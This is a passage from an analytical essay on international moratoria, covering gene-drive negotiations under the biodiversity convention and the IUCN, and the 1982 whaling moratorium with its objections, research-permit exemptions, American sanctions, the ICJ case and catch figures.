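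The United States signed the Convention in 1993 but is not a party to it, because the Senate never ratified it. American universities did much of the early work on CRISPR-based drives, and the Pentagon's research agency has been among the field's main funders. American officials attend the meetings as observers and can lobby, but they can't block a decision. In decision 14/19 the parties also addressed their request to "other Governments", including the American one, but even a binding decision would not bind the United States.

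### From Cali to Yerevan

After 2018 the negotiations moved further away from a moratorium. By 2024 the main question was how to help poorer countries assess and use synthetic biology. At Cali the Convention's members agreed to draft an action plan on training and technology transfer and set up another expert group to study benefits and risks, according to Down To Earth's *Amid concurrence and disagreement over various issues, SBSTTA28 ends in Nairobi* (2026). The Outreach Network had argued beforehand that any further study of gene drives by the Convention's technology-scanning experts would repeat earlier work, since governments had already discussed gene drives under the Convention for almost a decade.

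Governments could not agree even on keeping an expert group. When the Convention's scientific advisory body met in Nairobi in July 2026, Egypt, South Africa and Tanzania wanted a new group, while Argentina, Panama and Zimbabwe opposed it. Sirinathsinghji and Lim (2026), in *CBD*, reported for Third World Network that Australia and New Zealand had also proposed ending the process. The opponents proposed a paragraph saying that continuing the group was "not necessary" at this time, and the delegates sent both versions to Yerevan in brackets.

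They hadn't agreed on the action plan either. The draft in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology* (2026) opened by offering ministers a choice between adopting the plan and merely taking note of it, and the word "voluntary" was also in dispute. The talks presented both opportunities and challenges for governing the technology, according to *CBD SBSTTA-28* by Samantha O'Loughlin, a geneticist at the research consortium Target Malaria, which is developing modified mosquitoes.

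The parties did reach agreement in Yerevan. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026), the official announcement, lists synthetic biology and the risk assessment of living modified organisms among the subjects of nearly 50 decisions. It gives no terms for either and announces no moratorium. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026), a long account of the key outcomes, covers the results on finance, subsidies, genetic data and the oceans but has no heading for synthetic biology. After ten years of negotiation, the demand for a global halt had become a much lower priority.

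### A vote in the conservation union

A moratorium came much closer to passing in the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which decides by vote. Its members include governments, public agencies, campaign groups and indigenous peoples' organisations. Its resolutions do not bind states, but conservation agencies and funders pay attention to them.

In 2016 the IUCN's members asked its leadership and expert commissions to assess gene drives and to refrain from endorsing research on them until the assessment was done. This was a small moratorium, covering only the union's own endorsement, and its ending condition was achievable. The union published its assessment in 2019 and then drafted a policy.

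The policy came to a vote in Abu Dhabi in October 2025 as Motion 087, alongside Motion 133, which asked for a moratorium on the genetic engineering of wild species. That moratorium would have covered far more than gene drives, including modifications that spread no faster than ordinary genes. The members adopted the policy and rejected the moratorium, as EnviroNews Nigeria reported in *Reactions as IUCN Congress votes to adopt Policy on Synthetic Biology*.

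The moratorium reportedly failed by a single vote. The IUCN counts governmental members separately from the rest, and a motion needs a majority in both groups, so a one-vote defeat in one group does not mean that the whole membership was evenly split.

The adopted policy calls for case-by-case decisions. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research, a coalition of researchers, welcomed it in its *Outcome Statement IUCN World Conservation Congress 2025* (2025), while accepting that it was "not a blanket endorsement of synthetic biology". According to News Ghana's *IUCN Adopts Science-Based Policy on Synthetic Biology for Conservation* (2025), the policy had been through two years of consultation, whereas a small group of members had proposed the moratorium in 2025. The moratorium's sponsors might have won with another year to build support.

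It is less clear what they would have gained by winning. Majority voting makes a moratorium easier to adopt because those who vote against it don't have to consent, but an IUCN majority can't forbid a laboratory or a government to do anything. The Convention decides by consensus, so persuading one more government would have mattered only if it was the last one objecting.

### The case for a halt and the case against

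The best argument for a moratorium is that the usual way of testing a new technology may not work for gene drives. A regulator normally allows a small trial, watches what happens and stops if it goes badly. With a drive designed to sustain itself, a small trial may become a full release, and no one has shown in the wild that a second drive could reliably undo the first. (Some newer designs are supposed to fade out after a few generations. They would weaken this argument considerably if they worked as intended.)

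Consent is a separate difficulty. Researchers can ask the villages where they want to release mosquitoes, and a national regulator can speak for the country, but neither the villages nor the regulator can agree on behalf of people across the border. La Via Campesina's representative feared for crops and farm animals, and the farmers he spoke for would have no say in another country's risk assessment. People across the border have a reasonable claim to be asked before a change they may be unable to reverse, even if the experts are right that it is safe.

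One argument against a moratorium is that malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year by the World Health Organization's estimates, most of them young children in Africa. A speaker named Djibo, quoted in The Ghana Report's *IUCN Abu Dhabi Congress Sets New Course*, said it kills nearly one child every minute, which is about right. He valued the IUCN's decision because it kept every option open when progress against the disease had stalled. Conservationists also have reasons to keep gene drives available. Researchers in Hawaii are doing laboratory work on gene drives against avian malaria, which threatens native birds in places too remote for conventional methods.

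Opponents of a moratorium also argue that it would prevent the research needed to find out whether gene drives are dangerous. Crisanti told Scientific American in 2016 that he was very relieved at the refusal, and he and others worried that a freeze would hamper their work. Sirinathsinghji and Lim fairly counter that the Convention's own experts found few demonstrated benefits of synthetic biology for biodiversity so far, and that some members of the group disputed even those. But this lack of evidence is a poor reason to stop the research that could provide it.

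Much of this disagreement depends on what the moratorium would cover. The malaria argument is strong against a freeze on laboratory research. It is much weaker against a freeze on releases while no drive is ready for use, because the freeze can't cause deaths when there is nothing to release. The irreversibility argument is a strong reason not to release a self-sustaining drive, but it has little force against studying one in a secure cage. The campaigners of 2018 asked for a halt to experiments as well as releases, which brought them into conflict with the scientists over experiments, where their own case was weakest.

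A ban confined to releases would still worry researchers, with some reason, because few funders will pay for a decade of laboratory work on a product that nobody may use. If lifting the ban required another decision of the Convention, a single objector could also keep it in force indefinitely. A moratorium on releasing self-sustaining drives that expired on a set date unless the parties renewed it would largely meet both objections, but every party would still have to agree to it before it could begin.

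### What one government could do

National governments don't have to wait for an international agreement, as Burkina Faso showed. Target Malaria, which the Gates Foundation and Open Philanthropy have funded, had worked in the country since 2012. In 2019 it released modified sterile male mosquitoes in one village. On 11 August 2025, with the approval of the national regulators, it released another modified strain, designed to produce mostly male offspring. Neither strain contained a gene drive, but the consortium meant the releases as steps towards one, to build experience and public trust.

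A week later the authorities sealed the buildings that held the modified mosquitoes. On 22 August the research ministry announced that the government was stopping all of Target Malaria's activities in the country and that the samples would be destroyed. The announcement gave no date or condition for resuming, so it was closer to a ban on the project than to the suspension that press reports often called it. The consortium replied that it had complied with the country's laws throughout and was ready to cooperate with the authorities.

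No decision of the Convention had required this. The insects carried no gene drive, so the conditions in paragraph 11 of decision 14/19 did not apply, and a global moratorium limited to gene-drive releases would not have covered the August release. The military government acted within eleven days of the release and went further than the Convention's members had ever come close to going.

Burkina Faso's government could stop the work because it held all the powers that, internationally, are divided among states. It could give the researchers binding orders, inspect and close their insectary, and overrule the regulators who had approved the work. But its order had no force in the other countries where Target Malaria's partners worked, and it could not have stopped Ghana or Mali from releasing a gene drive just across the border. It could have asked the Convention's members to forbid the release,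 but Ghana and Mali are members too, and either could have blocked the decision.

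## What exemptions and exits do: the 1982 decision on commercial whaling

The whaling moratorium is binding, unlike the UN resolutions on executions. Its supporters did not need everyone's consent, which the Convention on Biological Diversity would have required, and in 1982 they outvoted the main whaling states. But the whaling convention gave those states four lawful ways to continue whaling, and over the next 37 years whaling states used all four.

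### How the commission makes a rule

Most of the governments that signed the whaling convention in 1946 wanted to keep hunting. The Centre for International Law's *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946) gives their aim as conserving whales to "make possible the orderly development of the whaling industry". The governments put the detailed rules, such as seasons, protected species and catch limits, in an annex called the schedule, which the International Whaling Commission (IWC) can change without a new treaty.

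A change to the schedule needs three-quarters of the votes cast, and abstentions don't count. It must rest on scientific findings and take account of the interests of the whaling industry and its customers. Anything else, such as a resolution urging a government to stop whaling, needs only a simple majority.

Members have ninety days from the commission's notice to object to a new catch limit. An objection delays the limit for every member by another ninety days, during which others can object too. Objectors stay exempt until they withdraw their objections. Because of the delay, no whaling state has to accept a limit before finding out whether its competitors will.

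### How the opponents of whaling got their majority

Any government can join the convention by writing to the United States, which keeps the treaty documents. The country doesn't need a whaling fleet or even a coast. A group that is losing votes in the commission can therefore try to recruit new members.

The IWC had about twenty members through the 1970s, and eight to ten of them voted with Japan, according to a staff report in the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Review of the 34th International Whaling Commission Meeting* (1982). Changing the schedule takes a three-quarters majority, so six opponents can block a change in a vote of twenty. A ban on hunting sperm whales failed in 1980 by 14 votes to 6, as NZPA-Reuter's *I.W.C. rejects bid to ban sperm-whale hunt* reported. A ban on all commercial whaling failed the next year by 16 to 8, according to Reuters (1981).

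Between 1980 and 1982 eighteen countries joined the commission, most of them sympathetic to the opponents of whaling. On 23 July 1982, in Brighton, England, the commission voted to end commercial whaling by 25 to 7, or 78% of the votes cast, with 5 abstentions. If two of the five abstaining states had voted no, the proposal would have failed.

The sponsors also had to reassure their own allies. The Netherlands feared that the whaling states would leave the commission together, and Switzerland abstained partly out of concern for the commission's future. (The convention makes a joint exit easy. After one member gives notice, others have a month to do the same and leave on the same day.) So the sponsors delayed the halt by three years. They also let the whaling states restore most of the 1983 quotas that a committee had cut earlier in the week, which added about 6,000 whales to the permitted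 catch. For example, the limit for Southern Hemisphere minkes, a small and relatively plentiful species, rose from a proposed 2,467 back to 7,072. The whaling states did not promise in return to accept the halt without objecting.

### What the 1982 text requires

The decision became paragraph 10(e) of the schedule. It sets catch limits for commercial whaling at zero, starting with the 1985/86 season for open-ocean whaling and the 1986 season for coastal whaling. The commission must keep the provision under review "based upon the best scientific advice". By 1990, it had to assess the decision's effects on whale stocks and consider setting other limits.

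The commission had to consider other limits but did not have to adopt any, and the zero catch limits have no expiry date. The Netherlands proposed ending the halt after ten years but withdrew the amendment during the Brighton meeting. The notice to governments in the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule to the International Convention* (1982) describes the limits as zero "until the Commission decides otherwise". Later editions of the schedule omit those words, but raising a limit still requires a new three-quarters vote.

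According to the House Committee on Foreign Affairs staff report, the sponsors preferred zero limits to a declared moratorium because whaling states would then need three-quarters of the votes for each stock they wanted to hunt. A little over a quarter of the votes, which could block a ban before 1982, has since been enough to keep the ban in place.

The moratorium is also limited to killing "for commercial purposes", and the commission sets separate limits for indigenous peoples who hunt for subsistence. Japan's delegate complained in 1982 that the United States wanted its Alaskan hunters to go on taking bowheads, a species with fewer than 4,000 animals left, while voting to protect hundreds of thousands of minkes. The answer was that the Alaskans needed the whales for food and culture. That distinction is reasonable, but it is not about the survival of a species. The moratorium does not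 cover dolphins or most small whales.

### Objections

Four governments objected in time to the IWC's ban on commercial whaling, and two of the objections still stand, according to the notes to the official schedule, which the Dutch government reprinted in Officiële bekendmakingen's *Verdrag tot regeling van de walvisvangst (met Reglement)*. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Petition calls on Antigua and Barbuda to support a ban on commercial whaling* (2026) reports that the IWC has banned commercial whaling "globally" since 1986, which might lead a reader to think that every whaling nation agreed.

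| Voted no in 1982 | Objected | What it did next |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | No | Accepted the zero limits |
| Iceland | No | Left in 1992, rejoined in 2002 with a reservation |
| Japan | Yes | Withdrew its objection in 1987–88, used research permits, left in 2019 |
| Norway | Yes | Keeps its objection and hunts commercially |
| Peru | Yes | Withdrew its objection in July 1983 |
| South Korea | No | Accepted the zero limits |
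| Soviet Union | Yes | Russia keeps the objection but has no commercial hunt |

One whaling state, Spain, did vote for the decision. It still hunted fin whales but was already planning to close its industry, and the next day the commission gave it a three-year quota to use while it wound the industry down.

Peru withdrew its objection at the end of the commission's 1983 meeting, apparently in return for keeping its quotas until the halt began. Dekker's *Whaling nations break ranks as end in sight* described that meeting as the final disintegration of the whaling states' voting bloc. Japan withdrew its objection in stages between May 1987 and April 1988, under threat of American sanctions. It could not object again, because the period for objecting had ended years earlier.

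Norway had warned before the vote that it would object if the commission adopted a ban without scientific grounds. It stopped commercial whaling for a few years, then resumed in 1993. Its whaling breaks no rule, because the zero limits have never applied to Norway.

A government can also object to just the part of a decision that affects it. When the commission created a whale sanctuary around Antarctica in 1994, Japan objected only to the sanctuary's protection of Antarctic minkes, the whales its ships were hunting there.

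### Research permits

Japan was hunting those minkes under Article VIII of the convention, which lets any member give its own nationals permits to kill whales for scientific research and decide how many they may take. The article exempts the hunt from the rest of the convention, including the catch limits and the sanctuaries. Permit holders must process the whales as far as practicable, and the government directs what happens to the proceeds, so Japan could lawfully sell the meat.

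The drafters of 1946 probably had small samples in mind, but they wrote no maximum into the article. The only check is that a government must send its proposed permits to the IWC in time for the Scientific Committee, the commission's advisory body of whale biologists and statisticians, to comment on them. The committee can't refuse a permit, so the government that wants the hunt usually decides whether it counts as research.

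Critical resolutions sometimes had a modest effect. In 1989 the commission asked Iceland to reconsider its plan to kill 90 whales for research, and Iceland reduced the number to 68, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Japan Protests Whale-Hunting Moratorium*. Japan and Norway received similar criticism but indicated that they would go ahead with their plans. Japan relied on permits for more than thirty years and continued to do so after the International Court of Justice ruled against its Antarctic programme in 2014.

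### Leaving and coming back

Iceland voted against the 1982 decision but didn't object within the time allowed, so the zero limits applied to it. It left the convention in June 1992 and rejoined in October 2002 with a reservation, a statement that excluded paragraph 10(e) for Iceland. This gave it the exemption it could have had twenty years earlier, without leaving, by objecting on time.

In its reservation, Iceland promised not to authorise commercial whaling before 2006, or after that while the commission's talks on a new management scheme were making progress. The talks stalled, and Iceland resumed commercial whaling in October 2006.

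Nineteen governments objected to the reservation, according to the Treaty Database's *International Convention for the regulation of whaling*, a Dutch government record of the treaty's parties. Portugal pointed out that Iceland had been a member in 1982 and had let the deadline pass. Italy, Mexico and New Zealand refused to treat Iceland as a party. Most of the others rejected the reservation but accepted Iceland as a fellow member. Sweden also claimed that Iceland was now a party without the benefit of its reservation.

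Iceland replied that Sweden's position had no basis in law. When one state objects to another's reservation, the usual rule is that the provision concerned still does not apply between them, unless the objecting state refuses to have the treaty in force between the two. Norway argued that the commission's decision to accept Iceland's membership in October 2002 bound everyone and closed the matter. No court has ruled on the dispute.

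Portugal's argument seems the strongest on principle, because if any member can leave and return without a rule it dislikes, the ninety-day deadline means very little. But Iceland's opponents had to choose between accepting a member that was exempt from the moratorium and keeping out a whaling state that would be exempt anyway.

### Leaving for good

In 2018 Japan proposed that the commission reopen commercial whaling, and lost by 41 votes to 27, as the campaign group Earth Island Institute reported. It would have needed 51 of those 68 votes. In December Japan gave notice that it would leave. The convention requires a country to give notice by 1 January to leave on 30 June. Japan resumed commercial whaling on 1 July 2019.

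Leaving the convention also ended Japan's Antarctic hunt. Japan could no longer use Article VIII, and the law of the sea requires states to work through international organisations to conserve whales, so a commercial hunt on the high seas would have been hard to defend legally just after Japan had left the main whaling organisation. Japan now hunts in its own waters, up to 200 nautical miles from its coast.

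### Why the review never ended the moratorium

The Scientific Committee did much of the work that paragraph 10(e) called for. In 1990 it estimated the number of minke whales in the Southern Hemisphere at about 760,000. Later estimates from surveys were lower but still in the hundreds of thousands. The committee also found substantial numbers of minkes in the North Atlantic. Some other species remained badly depleted, so the findings supported a limited hunt of some stocks and continued protection for the rest.

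The commission still needed a safer way to calculate catch limits. Its existing method, adopted in the 1970s, used the maximum sustainable yield (MSY), the largest catch that a stock can replace year after year, and the stock size at which whales produce that yield. A stock at that size could support a catch of up to 90% of the MSY. For each 1% that the stock fell short, the limit dropped by a tenth:

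catch limit = 0.9 × MSY × (1 − *s*/10)

Here *s* is the shortfall in per cent, from 0 to 10. A shortfall of 5% halves the limit, and 10% reduces it to zero. Applying the formula required more accurate stock estimates than anyone had, so it was less cautious than it looks. In 1982 most of the Scientific Committee concluded that the Committee had overestimated one stock, the Bryde's whales off Peru, by a factor of two to six.

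Its replacement, the Revised Management Procedure, uses only past catches and population estimates from sighting surveys. It lowers the catch limit when the estimates are uncertain and sets the limit at zero for any stock below 54% of its estimated size before hunting began. The developers tested the procedure by simulating a hundred years of whaling with biased surveys and false catch records to see whether the simulated whales survived.

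The Scientific Committee unanimously recommended the finished procedure in 1993, but the commission declined to adopt it. The committee's chairman, the British biologist Philip Hammond, resigned in protest. In his resignation letter he asked what the point was of having a scientific committee if the commission treated its unanimous recommendations with contempt.

The commission accepted the procedure a year later. Animal People's *Whales for missiles*, a report in an animal-protection newspaper, warned that the moratorium might end within a year. But the commission had decided not to use the procedure until it had rules on inspection and enforcement, which the two sides could not agree on. They argued over whether international observers should sail on every whaling ship, whether governments should keep DNA records so that meat on sale could be traced to a lawful catch, and who would pay.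 They also disagreed about research permits and about whether a finished scheme would automatically lift the ban.

The demand for inspection was reasonable. Russian scientists had revealed in the early 1990s that Soviet fleets had falsified their catch records for decades, and a catch limit is of little use if nobody can check the catch. The whaling states also had reason to be suspicious, because some of the governments asking for more inspection opposed all commercial whaling, even if it was well inspected. By 2006 the members accepted that the talks had reached an impasse.

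Meanwhile, the zero catch limits stayed in force by default. The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* (1998) shows that the secretary only had to substitute the next season's dates in the tables of limits. The condition for ending the moratorium required a scientific assessment but left the decision to a political vote. The assessment did not change enough votes, as Herzog and Parson would predict for a coalition that includes members who object to whaling on principle. For example, in Defra's *80th anniversary of International Whaling Commission*, a British government statement from 2026, the responsible minister calls commercial whaling an "unnecessarily cruel practice".

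### Whether the exits saved the rule or emptied it

The right to object probably made the moratorium possible. Without it, whaling states are unlikely to have agreed in 1946 to let a three-quarters majority set their catch limits. They would more likely have insisted on unanimity, and Japan or Norway could then have blocked the 1982 decision, just as a few governments could block a halt to gene drives.

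An objecting state also remains a member of the commission, so it must still report its catches, send the commission its whaling laws and submit its research permits for comment. Other governments get regular chances to press it to change its mind, and it can do so by withdrawing its objection, as Peru did. Iceland instead left the commission for ten years and rejoined with a reservation to the moratorium.

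The counterargument is that the exits most helped the states that most wanted to hunt. The American delegate to the 1989 meeting, William Evans, told the Los Angeles Times: "There really has not been a moratorium on whaling." He was exaggerating, since Brazil and South Korea had voted against the decision but ended their commercial hunts without filing formal objections. But he was right about the governments determined to continue, because Japan, Norway and Iceland were by then all killing whales under research permits.

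Some of these exits did more damage than others. Norway's objection is at least open, so the other members of the commission know that Norway rejects the limits and can respond. The research exemption let Japan accept the limits and send a fleet to the Antarctic anyway, and it drew the Scientific Committee into years of argument about whether the killing was science. A country could also use the exemption at any time and for any number of whales, whereas it has to file an objection within a few months of the decision.

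Japan's departure suggests that keeping a state in the commission is not always better than letting it leave. Antarctic minke whales fared worse while Japan was a member with a research exemption than after it left. That doesn't prove that the commission should have forced Japan out in the 1980s, when the country had a larger industry and might have taken other whaling states with it. The commission might have done better to keep the right to object and limit research catches, but it could not have imposed that limit by amending the schedule. The research exemption in Article VIII is part of the treaty itself, so changing it would have required a new agreement with the whaling states.

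### The deadlock in Hobart

The commission held its seventieth meeting in Hobart, Australia, from 27 September to 2 October 2026, forty years after the zero limits took effect. Antigua and Barbuda proposed a resolution on the "sustainable use" of whales that outlined a route back to commercial whaling, with Palau, St Kitts and Nevis, St Lucia and Togo as co-sponsors. *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026), an article by the environmental news service Mongabay, reports that Grenada, which was not a co-sponsor, withdrew the resolution on the last day. Antigua and Barbuda had proposed similar resolutions in 2022 and 2024, which were also withdrawn.

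The resolution would not have lifted the moratorium even if it had passed. It needed only a simple majority, but raising a catch limit takes a three-quarters majority. Supporters of whaling had already won a simple-majority vote in 2006, when a declaration that the moratorium was no longer necessary passed by 33 to 32, but the catch limits stayed at zero.

Antigua and St Lucia had both voted for the moratorium in 1982. St Lucia's delegate that year compared killing sperm whales to "casting Rodin statues into dinner plates". Environmental groups believe that Japan has since built an alliance of African and Caribbean members to represent its interests, according to the German newspaper Rhein-Zeitung. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer cites observers who link Antigua's position to Japanese aid. Aid doesn't prove that Japan bought a vote, because governments can change their views for other reasons.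 But the open membership that gave opponents of whaling their majority in 1982 has also allowed supporters of whaling to recruit members.

The opponents of whaling could not change the schedule either. Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay have sought a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic since the late 1990s, and in Hobart the proposal fell four votes short of three-quarters. Two supporters, Finland and Luxembourg, were absent, but their votes would not have been enough. A sanctuary would make little difference while the zero limits are in force. If the commission ever raised them, commercial whaling would remain illegal in the sanctuary until another three-quarters vote allowed it.

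Norway told the meeting that whales must in principle remain available for use. Iceland's government has announced a bill for spring 2027 that could permanently end commercial whaling in Icelandic waters. If parliament passes it, one of the three countries that still hunt whales commercially will stop without any change to the schedule.

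## Who made whaling states comply, and how far catches fell

The IWC can set a catch limit, but it can't punish a country that exceeds one. Article IX of the whaling convention leaves each government to prosecute its own whalers, which may deter a captain from breaking his country's rules but doesn't stop a government that has decided to allow whaling. In the 1980s the main pressure on whaling states came from the United States, which could threaten their access to American markets and fishing grounds.

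### What catch reports were worth without observers

Until 1972 the IWC had no independent inspectors and relied on whaling countries to report their own catches. Soviet fleets whaled illegally around the world for thirty years, starting in 1948. *What's the catch?* (Ivashchenko and Clapham, 2015) estimates that they left about 179,000 whales unreported. That is some 6,000 a year, nearly as many as all whaling states reported killing commercially in 1986. The estimate is unusually good for a secret activity because Soviet officials sent false records to the commission but kept true ones for their own researchers, which Russia declassified in the 1990s.

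Those records also showed that Japan had overstated the lengths of its sperm whales, a practice whalers called "stretching". The IWC had set a minimum length of 11.6 metres for the species, which protected most females because few grow that long. Clapham and Ivashchenko (2016), in *Stretching the truth*, compared the secret logs of one Soviet fleet with Japan's reported figures from the same southern waters between 1960 and 1971. The Soviet fleet killed 5,536 females, of which 2.8% reached the legal length. Japan reported 5,799 females and claimed that 98% were long enough. Most of Japan's reported lengths fell between 11.6 and 12.0 metres, a range far too narrow for a real population.

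In 1972 the IWC put international observers on factory ships, and the share of females that Japan reported as longer than the old 11.6-metre minimum dropped to 9%. Clapham and Ivashchenko credit the observers, but the commission also cut the minimum to 9.2 metres that year, so Japanese crews no longer had any reason to record shorter whales as 11.6 metres long. The drop is strong evidence that Japan had cheated before 1972 and weaker evidence that observers stopped it. Observers certainly missed some violations, because one inspector couldn't stand on deck 24 hours a day, and some colluded with the crews.

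Better detection might not have been enough. In 1965 the commission's own report referred to "massive evidence" that whalers were breaking the size limit on a large scale. The report didn't name any country, and the commission took no action.

### How American law supplied a penalty

The US Congress wrote two laws to fill the gap, both named after their sponsors. The Pelly Amendment of 1971 covers international fishery conservation programmes in general, including whaling. The Packwood-Magnuson Amendment of 1979 covers only whaling. The US Supreme Court's *Japan Whaling Association et al v. American Cetacean Society et al* (1986) describes how they work together:

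1. The Secretary of Commerce monitors foreign whaling and promptly investigates anything that might justify action.
2. If the Secretary finds that a country's nationals are whaling in a way that "diminishes the effectiveness" of the whaling convention, he certifies this to the President.
3. Under the Pelly Amendment, the President may then ban imports of fish products from that country, or do nothing.
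4. Under the Packwood-Magnuson Amendment, the Secretary of State must cut the country's fishing allocation in American waters by at least half.

Neither law requires a breach of the treaty for sanctions. Congress passed the Pelly Amendment because Danish boats were catching Atlantic salmon on the high seas despite an international ban. Denmark had exempted itself from the ban by formally objecting, so Congress knew it was threatening a country that the ban did not bind. Japan's objection to the whaling moratorium likewise gave it no protection from American sanctions.

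Congress passed the second law in response to how presidents had used the first. Five times between 1971 and 1978, the Secretary certified countries for exceeding whaling quotas. Each time the offender promised to comply, and the President imposed no sanctions. The threat of sanctions had arguably worked, but Congress thought this too lenient and made the loss of fishing rights automatic after certification. The Secretary still decided whether to certify a country, so officials could avoid a sanction by declining to do so.

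In 1976 the United States took control of fishing within 200 nautical miles of its coast, and Japanese fleets needed its permission to fish there. Japanese trade groups estimated that losing half of Japan's allocation would cost $1.8 billion, according to the US Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Petitioners*. The groups were arguing against the sanction and had reason to give a high figure, but even a small fraction of that amount would probably have exceeded the profits from whaling.

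Other whaling states had less to lose. Norway had no fishing allocation in American waters, so the United States could hurt it only with an import ban. The United States had already certified the Soviet Union in 1985 for hunting minke whales.

### The bargain with Japan

Japan had objected both to the moratorium and to an earlier zero limit on sperm whales in the western North Pacific. In autumn 1984 American officials warned that they might use the two laws if Japan kept hunting sperm whales there. On 13 November the two governments exchanged letters setting out a two-stage deal. If Japan withdrew its sperm whale objection, effective April 1988, it could take 400 of the animals in each of the 1984 and 1985 coastal seasons without being certified. If it also withdrew its objection to the moratorium, it could take 200 a year in 1986 and 1987 and continue some other commercial whaling until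 April 1988.

Several American conservation groups had sued a few days earlier to make the Secretary of Commerce, Malcolm Baldrige, certify Japan at once. They argued that any hunting above an IWC limit diminished the convention's effectiveness, so he had no choice. Two lower courts agreed. Japan completed the first stage in December 1984 but then told Baldrige that it would complete the second, accepting the moratorium, only if the United States got the ruling reversed.

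On 30 June 1986 the Supreme Court reversed the ruling by five votes to four. The majority noted that Japan had used its right to object and was not in breach of the convention. It also reasoned that Congress had never defined "diminishes the effectiveness", and that Baldrige could reasonably think a firm promise to stop would protect more whales than a sanction that might not work. Japan gave notice that year that it was withdrawing its objection.

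Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, accused Secretary Baldrige of rewriting the law. In July 1984 Baldrige had agreed in a letter to Senator Packwood that any commercial whaling after the moratorium took effect would be subject to certification. Four months later he signed a deal that permitted such whaling. Marshall also read Japan's promise more carefully than the majority did. He wrote that Japan had agreed to withdraw an objection, and he saw no sign that it had pledged to stop commercial whaling.

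Both sides were partly right. Japan kept to the sperm whale limits, taking 200 in 1986 and 188 in 1987, according to the IWC's list of catches. Its total catch, across all legal categories, fell from 2,769 whales in 1986 to 241 in 1988, a cut of 91%. An immediate sanction could hardly have cut the catch further, and it might have led Japan to keep its objection permanently. But the American negotiators had only got Japan to give up its objection, and the convention still allowed whaling under research permits. Japan sent its fleet to the Antarctic under one in the 1987/88 season, and by 2005 it was killing 1,243 whales a year.

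### Why the threat wore off

The fishing threat depended on the United States having fish to withhold. Under the 1976 law, foreign fleets could take only the surplus that American fishermen left. The American fleet grew quickly, partly because the same law reserved the fish for it, and by the late 1980s there was little surplus. When the United States certified Japan in 1988 over its research hunt, President Reagan withheld Japan's remaining fishing privileges, but they were no longer worth much, and Japan continued the hunt.

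That left the Pelly Amendment. The United States certified Norway in 1986, and Norway suspended commercial whaling after the 1987 season. When Norway resumed in 1993, the Clinton administration certified it again but imposed no sanctions, and no president has banned a country's fish because of whaling. Import bans would hurt American buyers and could provoke retaliation, a risk the Justice Department had raised about Japan in 1986. After a few presidents declined to impose sanctions, certification had little more force than a formal complaint.

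Japan and Norway were also American allies, and the United States had to weigh whaling against trade and military bases. When a single government enforces a rule on everyone's behalf, it is likely to stop once enforcement conflicts with its other interests.

Private groups also applied some pressure. Greenpeace organised a boycott of Icelandic fish in the late 1980s that made exporters lose several contracts, and Iceland took no whales between 1990 and 2002. From the mid-2000s, the activist group Sea Shepherd chased and obstructed the Japanese fleet in the Antarctic. Japan blamed the harassment when it ended its 2010/11 season early, with 173 whales caught, compared with 508 the season before. Sea Shepherd had no legal enforcement powers, and its methods endangered crews on both sides.

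### Australia takes Japan to court

In 2010 Australia sued Japan at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, over JARPA II, the second phase of Japan's Antarctic research programme. Australia could sue only because both countries had already accepted the court's jurisdiction over such disputes. Japan argued that the case fell under an exception for maritime boundary disputes, but the judges unanimously disagreed.

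Australia claimed that JARPA II was not for scientific research, so the convention's research exemption didn't apply. Without the exemption, Australia argued, Japan was violating the zero catch limits on commercial whaling, the protection of fin whales in the Southern Ocean Sanctuary, and the ban on using factory ships to hunt any whales except minkes. Japan replied that the exemption covered the whole programme.

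The court held that a government may grant the permits, but that whether they are for research can't depend simply on that government's opinion. According to the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 31 March 2014* (2014), the judges asked first whether the programme involved scientific research, and then whether its design and implementation, including the number of whales killed, were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives.

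Under this test, the judges didn't have to define science or work out what Japanese officials privately wanted. They rejected a four-part definition of science that Australia had proposed. Selling the meat did not by itself disqualify the programme, because the convention allows it, but a government could not fund its research by killing more whales than the research needed.

The court found that JARPA II "can broadly be characterized as scientific research", which met the first part of the test, but it failed the second because the evidence did not show that its design was reasonable. ELAW's *Whaling in the Antarctic (Australia v. Japan)*, a case summary by an environmental law network, quotes the ruling. The plan was to kill 850 minke whales a year, about twice the number in the last years of the previous programme, plus 50 fin and 50 humpback whales. The court found no evidence that Japan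 had studied whether it could replace some of the killing with other methods, such as taking small tissue samples from living whales.

Killing far fewer whales than planned also weakened Japan's case. Over nine seasons the fleet killed an average of 433 minkes a year, 18 fin whales in total and no humpbacks. Sea Shepherd's obstruction explains part of the shortfall, but if the research could continue for nine years with half the planned sample, it is hard to believe that it needed all of it.

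The court ruled against Japan by twelve votes to four. It ordered Japan to revoke the existing permits and grant no more under that programme, according to *Whale Wars Day of Judgment* (2014), a same-day post on the international law blog Opinio Juris. Japan obeyed, and its fleet killed no whales in the Antarctic in the 2014/15 season. Japan then designed a new programme that would kill fewer whales, and resumed whaling there the next season.

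The number of whales Japan killed in the Antarctic barely changed after the judgment. Japan killed 1,302 in the five seasons before it and 1,337 in the five seasons after, including one season when it killed none. The judgment did cut the planned catch by about two-thirds, so it probably prevented a return to the larger hunts of the mid-2000s. But the court had ruled against a particular programme because it was badly matched to its aims, and Japan could respond by changing the programme.

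In October 2015 Japan also made the case hard to repeat by excluding disputes over living resources of the sea from its acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction. States choose whether to accept that jurisdiction, and a state that loses a case can narrow its acceptance before the next claim.

### How far catches fell

Most of the fall in legal whaling came before the moratorium. The IWC's combined commercial limits for all species fell from 45,673 whales in 1973 to 12,371 in 1982, a cut of 73%. Actual catches could differ greatly from the limits, as the Soviet record shows.

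The table shows the catches governments reported after the moratorium took effect, grouped by the legal route each hunt used. It leaves out subsistence hunting by indigenous peoples and small illegal catches, most of them South Korean.

| Year | Under objection | Under research permit | Under Iceland's reservation | By Japan outside the convention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 6,176 | 185 | 0 | 0 | 6,361 |
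| 1988 | 0 | 348 | 0 | 0 | 348 |
| 1995 | 218 | 540 | 0 | 0 | 758 |
| 2005 | 639 | 1,282 | 0 | 0 | 1,921 |
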